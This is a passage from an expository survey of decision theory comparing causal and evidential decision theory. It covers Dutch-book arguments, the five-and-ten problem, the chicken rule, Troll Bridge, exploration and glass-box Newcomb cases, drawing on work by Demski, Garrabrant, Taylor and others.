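| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

P is true exactly when the arm stays down. Raising it is therefore certain to lose $1, and keeping it down is certain to win $1. But the agent can't influence the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same probability p for P in evaluating both acts. Raising the arm is then worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down 11p − 10, so CDT recommends raising it. This looks worse for CDT than the case of the seller's boxes, because the agent makes a single choice and knows that raising the arm will lose $1.

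These figures use the standard account of counterfactuals, on which the past stays fixed and a small "miracle" breaks the laws. If we instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, CDT recommends keeping the arm down. Kment answers with another bet that has the same payoffs but concerns what the laws, whatever they are, guarantee given yesterday's *actual* state. With the laws held fixed, CDT assigns this claim the same probability for both acts and again recommends raising the arm.

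Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a proof in 2022, which Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent is almost sure is true. Let H be the claim that the universe began in a way that, if D is true, leads the agent to raise a hand. The agent considers two problems:

- In the bet on D, raising the hand pays a prize if D is true, and keeping it down pays the same prize if D is false.
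- In the Newcomb problem, the agent gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and $1,000 more for keeping the hand down.

It seems right to raise the hand in the bet on D, and causalists keep it down in the Newcomb problem. Write Pr↑ for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that the hand goes up, and Pr↓ for those on the supposition that it stays down. If D is true and the hand goes up, H must be true. If D is true and the hand stays down, H must be false. Therefore

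Pr↑(H) ≥ Pr↑(D) > Pr↓(not D) ≥ Pr↓(H).

The middle step makes raising the hand the better bet on D. If D has probability 0.9 whether or not the hand is raised, H is at least 90% likely if the hand goes up and at most 10% likely if it stays down. But a causalist who thinks that nobody can influence the past has to give H the same probability either way.

Fusco replies that the agent needn't have the same probabilities when it acts in the two problems. Different prizes lead it to expect different acts, and this changes what it believes about H. In Fusco's example, someone who lives in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted staying, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted going. If the person starts out 75% sure of staying, they value staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75, so they become surer of staying. In a Newcomb problem with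 the same two options, the same person becomes surer of going.

This shows how the beliefs can differ, but it doesn't seem to solve the problem. Suppose the causalist holds H fixed in the bet on D too, and let h be the probability of H after any amount of deliberation. If the hand goes up, D can be true only if H is true, so D has a probability of at most h. If the hand stays down, D is false whenever H is true, so "not D" has a probability of at least h. Raising the hand is therefore never the better bet, whatever h is. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and points out that the advice about the bus doesn't depend on it, but the payoff of a bet on D does depend on what the laws are.

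James Joyce has a different defence, which Fusco also discusses. He argues that if D is true, one of the two acts is impossible, so the agent isn't really deciding and should consider only the case where D is false. An agent that is almost sure of D would then base its choice entirely on a possibility it considers very unlikely.

Other causalists revise their account of counterfactuals. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, outlines a theory on which, had the agent chosen differently, neither the initial conditions nor the lawfulness of the world would have changed. Timothy Williamson and Alexander Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* ties the truth of certain counterfactuals to facts about the actual world, so that a causalist can bet sensibly on laws. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson argue that deterministic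 cases only require causalists to distinguish the counterfactuals that matter to a decision from others. These proposals could save CDT, but they show that it isn't enough to tell an agent to hold fixed whatever the act doesn't influence.

Kment combines the two theories. An agent should rate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. This amounts to following EDT if those facts determine the act and CDT if they don't. The agent should average the two ratings according to how likely it thinks each case is. Kment's agent therefore keeps the arm down in Ahmed's bet.

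The averaging may not satisfy causalists in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not unaffected facts determine the act, one-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 under CDT. If the weights are just the probabilities of those two cases, a 0.11% chance that unaffected facts determine the act is enough to favour one-boxing. Kment accepts that the theory disagrees with orthodox CDT about some Newcomb cases, and rejects the principle that an agent should always prefer a dominant act.

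### Bets that evidentialists lose

EDT also has losing bets, including Conitzer's bet with the white and black rooms. But *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for causalist thirders in a similar setting, a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem. Hitchcock's bets already guarantee a loss for causalist halfers, so the paper combines the two results into an argument against CDT.

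Arntzenius used his baseball bets to argue that evidentialists also end up foreseeably poorer. Before each bet, a predictor tells the agent whether it will win. Evidentialists always back the Red Sox and lose money on average, while causalists back the Yankees and gain. Ahmed and Price objected in 2012 that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong population of acts.

The averages look quite different if we separate the bets by what the predictor said:

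| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Backs the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

Backing the Red Sox is $1 better in both columns. Yankees backers do better overall only because their team wins 90% of the games, so they hear good news nine times as often. This explanation is very close to the causalist's reply about better rooms in Newcomb's problem, so evidentialists need a reason to accept it here and reject it there. They can say that the baseball bettor knows which column applies, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether the opaque box is full. That difference matters to anyone who thinks agents should choose on their present evidence, but it won't satisfy someone asking which way of betting makes people richer.

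A causalist could answer the Monday offer as Ahmed answered Wells's two-stage game in 2020, by saying that people who expect to act differently later don't face the same problem now. The CDT buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and the EDT buyer doesn't, so by Ahmed's standard their results aren't comparable. But the CDT buyer still faces a sure loss, which doesn't depend on comparing him with anyone else, and he still loses on average when the seller offers him only the boxes.

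### What a demand for consistency supports

By 2019 Demski thought the Dutch book came closer than his theorem about mixed strategies to the real reason for wanting the two expectations to agree. But he also saw a problem with using it to defend EDT. This kind of Dutch book shows that an agent values the same thing differently at two times. Both CDT and EDT are inconsistent over time in some problems, and he asked why this particular inconsistency, which only CDT has, should matter more than the others.

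In 2020 he gave a partial answer, for problems where the result depends only on what the agent actually does, not on what it would have done in other situations. If we draw the possible histories as a tree, choosing an act at one point changes nothing on the branches that don't pass through it. An EDT agent looking ahead therefore values a later act at its later conditional expected utility, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point, so it has no reason to want its later self to choose differently. The original Newcomb problem belongs to this class, but there a CDT agent would like to commit beforehand to taking one box.

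A causalist can instead define an agent as consistent if it wouldn't want to intervene on its later act alone. A CDT agent meets this definition, because changing only that act wouldn't change the prediction. Demski finds this definition less useful, since the agent would still choose to bind itself to one-boxing if it could do so early enough.

XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are outside the class, and in both an EDT agent does want to bind its later self. An agent that chooses its policy at the start and keeps to it has no such conflict in any of these problems. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a response to this kind of inconsistency. Demski's later work has also gone in this direction, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses several versions of updateless decision theory to study when agents would keep their own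 properties over time. A demand for consistency therefore supports updateless choice more directly than it supports EDT.

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't settle how to rate the policies, however. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that follows the policy it would have committed to before the first decision. In the story with the Monday offer, this agent refuses to pay the $0.20, because refusing both offers is certainly better. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday the agent still gives one of the boxes a causal expected utility of at least $0.50, and plans to buy it. It avoids a certain loss of $0.20 but loses $0.25 on average. An updateless EDT agent that also chooses on Monday buys nothing, provided that its policy is still evidence about Sunday's prediction.

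## Acts the agent is certain not to take

A bookmaker can make no money from an act that an agent is certain not to take, so the bets against CDT don't work for such acts. But the act's expected utility is undefined under EDT, because the ratio that defines a conditional probability becomes 0 ÷ 0.

An agent that knows itself well can easily be certain that it won't take some act. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic world, an accurate enough description gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will take. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth probability one, so a program that reasons this way and knows its own code and inputs is already certain what it will do. This problem remains in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which bases a theory of learning agents on a form of EDT and notes that the conditionals it needs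 are undefined wherever an agent's model gives probability zero to an act that its policy might take.

On its own, CDT's formula has the same problem. It contains Pr(C | K, A), the probability of the downstream facts given the upstream ones and the act, which is undefined when A has probability zero. A causal model supplies the missing probability because it includes a separate rule for how each variable responds to its direct causes. A rule such as "the agent gets whichever banknote it picks up" covers every note, including those the agent never touches.

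### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how an agent that wants only money can choose badly even between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the rules of its surroundings. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

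If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though no such proof seems possible. Two facts about logic explain why. First, a sentence "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Second, by Löb's theorem, if a system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in the system, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

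1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. Both halves of P are then true. The agent takes the five and gets $5, and it doesn't take the ten, so anything follows from its taking the ten.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's logic can establish this. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

The agent finds this proof and leaves the $10. Every step is valid, but "if I take the ten I get $0" is true only because the agent won't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't fix the problem, and changing the order in which the agent searches for proofs doesn't reliably fix it either. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the ten here, because it can easily prove what each bill is worth. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the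 environment is harder to predict.

An agent that uses probabilities can get stuck in the same way. If it is certain that it will take the five, its probabilities don't determine what it should expect from taking the ten. It may expect something terrible, in which case it will keep taking the five.

### Making every act possible

An obvious repair is exploration. An agent that occasionally takes the ten at random learns that it gets $10.

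Being unsure which act it will take isn't enough for an agent to evaluate its options correctly, because it may expect to take one of them only if something has gone wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will take the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose the right path is worth 10 more than the left, but the damage would reduce the agent's payoff by 100. Given that it goes right, the agent expects to be 90 worse off, so it always goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, it avoids the better path only because it has always avoided it.

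Exploration also has to be unpredictable to the agent. If the agent can tell when it is about to explore, it may treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. One solution is to make it take any act that it becomes too sure it won't take. For agents that search for proofs, the version known as the chicken rule makes an agent immediately take any act it proves it won't take. If the agent's logic is consistent, it can then never prove which bill it will take, so the spurious proof fails.

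However, an act done at random may have different effects from the same act done for a reason. In *Embedded Agency*, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A random theft might go unpunished as a one-off anomaly, but a settled disposition to steal would lose the applicant the job. This applicant would wrongly learn from exploration that stealing is profitable.

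*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a similar example with the two bills. A predictor with exactly the agent's beliefs pays the agent a large reward for being likely to take the five. The predictor doesn't know when the agent will explore, so when the agent does explore, the reward is the same whichever bill it takes, and the ten always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the ten. With a reward of $100, it ends up with about $10 a round when it could have had about $105. A causalist will say that the agent has learned the right lesson, since taking the five never influenced the prediction. The result is awkward for an evidentialist, because random trials have taught an EDT agent to choose like a causalist.

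Exploration can also be dangerous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski notes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule creates a further problem, which Demski presents in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits mostly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to get across a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and wading across is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, a troll blows it up and the payoff is −10.

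The agent follows EDT and is certain of anything it can prove. It also has a version of the chicken rule, under which it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and doesn't cross if it assigns probability zero to not crossing. The troll counts a crossing as dumb only if it results from this rule. If the agent's logic is consistent, the rule never applies, and the agent could cross safely. But it reasons as follows.

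1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent would then rate crossing at −10 and wading at 0, so expected utility would never lead it to cross.
3. If it crossed anyway, the chicken rule must have made it cross.
4. The troll blows up the bridge in exactly that case, so crossing would indeed lead to −10.
5. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore make it true that crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

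The agent finds the proof and wades. It would do so even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up. An agent that thought there was a 1% chance its logic was faulty, and believed the bridge was otherwise safe, should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Demski has come to think of this as "the real smoking lesion". A flaw in the agent's logic corresponds to the lesion. Crossing would be a sign of the flaw but wouldn't cause it, yet the agent stays off the bridge as if doing so could keep its logic sound. A rule based on counterfactuals can hold the state of the logic fixed, calculate a value of about 9.8, and cross. The case is harder to dismiss than that of the robots that couldn't observe their own preferences, since this agent has no such defect and goes wrong by following a valid proof.

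Past safe crossings don't protect the agent either. Demski reports that an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning and refining probabilities of mathematical claims, may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing. An evidentialist might answer that the agent should have kept to the policy it would have chosen before finding the proof. That requires a prior that leaves the right mathematical questions open, and nobody has shown how to construct one.

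### Is the agent really being foolish?

One commenter on Demski's post thought the reasoning was sane. In the original version, the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good, and the troll blows up the bridge if arithmetic is inconsistent. To prove the bridge is safe, the agent would have to prove its own logic is consistent, which a consistent system of this kind can't do. Demski agrees that this agent has good reason not to cross, but its certainty about the explosion bothers him. In the version with probabilities, the agent's refusal to cross seems plainly wrong to him, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

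When the discussion turned to chess, Demski thought it a mistake to reject a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate because only poor players sacrifice their queens and a poor player would bungle the checkmate. The commenter replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly avoid moves that look attractive on bad days. Demski agreed, but still objected to a player who thinks a move is dumb only because bad moves would follow it, and expects bad moves only because the first one was dumb. This fairly describes the agent at the bridge, which has no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb.

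Another commenter distinguished the agent's point of view from an onlooker's. An onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. The agent is still deciding whether to step onto the bridge and shouldn't reason this way. This is very close to the causalist's view of the smoking lesion.

Demski faces a dilemma. The chicken rule leaves agents vulnerable to the troll, but without it they are vulnerable to spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind, which are much more common.

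### The box that is full only for those who leave the other

A perfect predictor can make an act's probability zero even if the agent knows nothing about its own code. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski describes a version of Newcomb's problem with glass boxes. The small box holds $100. Omega runs a perfect simulation of the agent, in which the agent sees $1,000 in the large box. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, Omega puts $1,000 in the real large box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

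Suppose the agent now sees two full boxes. If it trusts what it sees and the description of the problem, it can infer that it will take only the large one. Taking both then has probability zero, so EDT can't calculate an expected payoff for it to compare with the $1,000. A causal model gives $1,100 for taking both, because picking up the small box doesn't empty the large one. But an agent disposed to take both never sees a full large box in reality and leaves with $100.

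Exploration fails here. If Omega's simulation includes the agent's random choices, the agent finds the large box empty whenever it would have taken both boxes. A rule against acts the agent is too sure of is even odder, because when the agent sees the full box, it becomes sure that it will take only one box, and the rule then requires it to take both.

Demski imagines an agent that plays many times and learns from the results. It sees a full large box only in rounds when it takes that box alone, so it never gets evidence about what would happen if it saw a full box and took both. If it starts out believing that taking both would be catastrophic, it takes one box and regularly gets $1,000. If it starts out believing that taking both would be wonderful, it is disposed to take both and gets $100, except in the rare rounds when it randomly takes one. In both cases, it correctly predicts that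 it will take only the large box whenever it sees that the box is full.

Results, like bets, can correct an agent's expectations only about acts it sometimes takes. Two agents can therefore predict everything they observe correctly and still act differently forever. In XOR blackmail, for example, a homeowner who always refuses to pay correctly expects termites whenever a letter comes, while one who always pays correctly expects none.

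Demski sees a possible way around the limit. An agent could run its own code on an imaginary observation to find out what it would do. It could also notice that the large box is empty in rounds when it would have taken both boxes. He didn't manage to turn these two kinds of data into a working learning method.

### Doubting the full box

If the agent suspects that it is in Omega's simulation, seeing a full box no longer proves that it will take only that box, so taking both can again have a positive probability.

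As in the ordinary Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, this doubt can lead even a CDT agent to take one box. If it expects to take one box and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $900 − 0.5 × $100 = $400.

This works because Omega actually runs a simulation. It doesn't help with the five-and-ten problem, where the agent is certain of its act even though there is no predictor. Demski points out that someone who allows this doubt here has little reason to exclude it elsewhere, for example in counterfactual mugging, where it changes the answer too. He also leaves open how an agent could learn which of its observations to doubt.

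### Limits of smaller and smaller exploration

Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* avoids actual exploration. Taylor observes that an agent stuck on the five is in a very unstable position, because its expectations become correct as soon as it gives the ten any probability. Her agent therefore consults an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including those of the agent's own acts. The oracle's answers must be limits of the answers that would be right if every possible answer had some small probability. The ten brings $10 however small the probability of taking it, so the limit is also $10 and the agent takes the ten every time.

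This improves on exploration because the agent gets a sensible figure for the five without having to take it. But the limit can depend on the sequence used to approach it. In the cosmic-ray example, if the chance of damage shrinks faster than the chance of going right by an ordinary random choice, then in the limit someone who goes right is healthy. If the chance of damage shrinks more slowly, someone who goes right is damaged. The mathematics doesn't determine which sequence to use.

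With Omega's glass boxes, as long as the agent believes what it sees, the probability of taking both boxes after seeing a full one is zero at every level of exploration, so there is no limit to take. Taylor also notes that her method can fail when an agent faces more than two options and decides in stages, because at the first stage the agent may expect to choose badly at the next. She lists Troll Bridge as an open question.

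One can also treat conditional probability as a basic notion instead of defining it as a ratio. The probability of getting $10 given that one takes the ten can then be 1 even if one never takes it. Philosophers have proposed this partly to deal with events of probability zero. It allows the right answer but also the wrong one, since an agent that never takes the ten could just as consistently think that taking it brings nothing. It also doesn't solve the troll problem if a proof that crossing leads to disaster still forces the agent to assign probability 1 to disaster given that it crosses. Demski would like a basic notion of conditional probability under which such proofs don't force this assignment, and acknowledges that this would be a radical departure.

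### Supposing that one has different code

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor considers a robot that learns its source code and then does X. To ask what would have happened if it had done Y, the robot seems to need a logical counterfactual, in which the same code outputs Y.

One response, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. While deciding, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each act. This view leaves agents vulnerable to spurious proofs. It also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because an observer who knows more may already be certain about an act that the agent was uncertain about when deciding.

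Taylor came to prefer the view that an agent's code depends on its policy. On this view, if the robot had done Y, it would have had different code and would have seen that code when it looked, so no contradiction arises. The spurious proof no longer applies either, because it relies on what the agent's actual code outputs, and an agent that supposes it takes the ten also supposes that it has different code. Schwarz similarly asks why followers of FDT should suppose a mathematical falsehood when they could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

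Demski objected that a world in which the agent has different code might differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. The most likely world in which an agent with that experience goes right might be one where going right usually gives 100. The agent would then go right because of a reward that isn't available in its own world. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimiser choosing the worse option, and agreed that her view is much like EDT, including in its trouble with the smoking lesion. Her proposal removes the logical contradiction, but it again raises the question of which other facts should change along with the act.

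### Demski's position in 2021

By 2021 Demski thought the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled, apart from working out the mathematics. He had concluded from his Dutch book that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, and from Troll Bridge that an agent shouldn't calculate its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he therefore proposes keeping them as separate quantities that agree in every real situation but may differ inside a hypothetical argument.

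Suppose that the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing the bridge both start at 10. The troll argument begins by assuming a proof that crossing leads to −10. Such a proof would lower the conditional expectation, but it needn't lower the counterfactual one, which this agent acts on. Under that assumption, the agent could still cross because crossing looks good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Step 2 of the argument then fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, the agent never gets the proof, and both expectations stay at 10.

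Demski hadn't constructed the mechanism needed to keep the two expectations equal. One weak requirement is that a counterfactual must be right about any act the agent actually takes. He shows that this isn't enough, using a repeated Newcomb problem in which no result can ever contradict a causalist's beliefs. The small box holds $1 and the large one holds up to $10. When an agent with those beliefs takes only the large box as an experiment and gets $10, it concludes that taking both would have brought $11. When it takes both and gets $1, it concludes that taking only the large box would have brought nothing.

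Demski regards this as a failure to learn. A causalist can fairly say that the agent has nothing to learn, because in the first case $11 really was available. Demski proposes instead to score beliefs with bets that are refunded when the agent doesn't do the act in question, so that only the results of acts actually taken count. That would favour the view that taking one box brings $10 and taking two brings $1, but it would do so by leaving out the claims that causalists care about.

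### What makes a causal counterfactual right?

Causalists have a good answer to the five-and-ten problem. Evidence from many other people and banknotes supports the rule that people get the banknote they pick up, and one can test that rule without seeing this agent take this banknote. But an evidentialist can use the same rule to form conditional expectations, as with the drug records, so the gap in the ratio formula doesn't settle the dispute.

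The two schools would use different rules for the glass boxes. Experience supports both the rule that money in a box stays there when someone picks up another box and the rule that Omega is never wrong. An agent that supposes it takes both boxes has to give up one of these rules. Causalists keep the rule about the money, and no observation can show that they should have kept the rule about Omega instead.

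It is also unclear where in a causal model an intervention should cut. Soares and Fallenstein note that a causal model treats the act as a single unit, although a real machine's act arises from many transistors. If some choices take more computation and might overheat the machine, a model that leaves out the transistors could omit this effect. Taylor adds that if a deterministic agent always takes the ten, the causal counterfactual in which it takes the five violates a physical law, and the violation might have other consequences. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that these questions look easy only because whoever writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, a division that an agent inside the world can't observe.

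Philosophers have precise theories of when counterfactuals are true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several, including one based on causal models. But Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, observes that people usually defend such theories by their fit with intuitive judgements or with English usage. This kind of defence is better at explaining what speakers mean by "would" than why an agent should use counterfactuals to make decisions.

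Even at the bridge, CDT's answer depends on how the troll defines a dumb reason. If only the chicken rule counts, CDT crosses. Suppose instead that the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses although its own calculation didn't recommend crossing. Then either recommendation is correct. If the calculation recommends crossing, the bridge would hold. If it recommends wading, an intervention that made the agent cross would set off the explosion. Two CDT agents with the same causal model could therefore face the same bridge every day, one always crossing and the other always wading, without either ever discovering an error in its beliefs.
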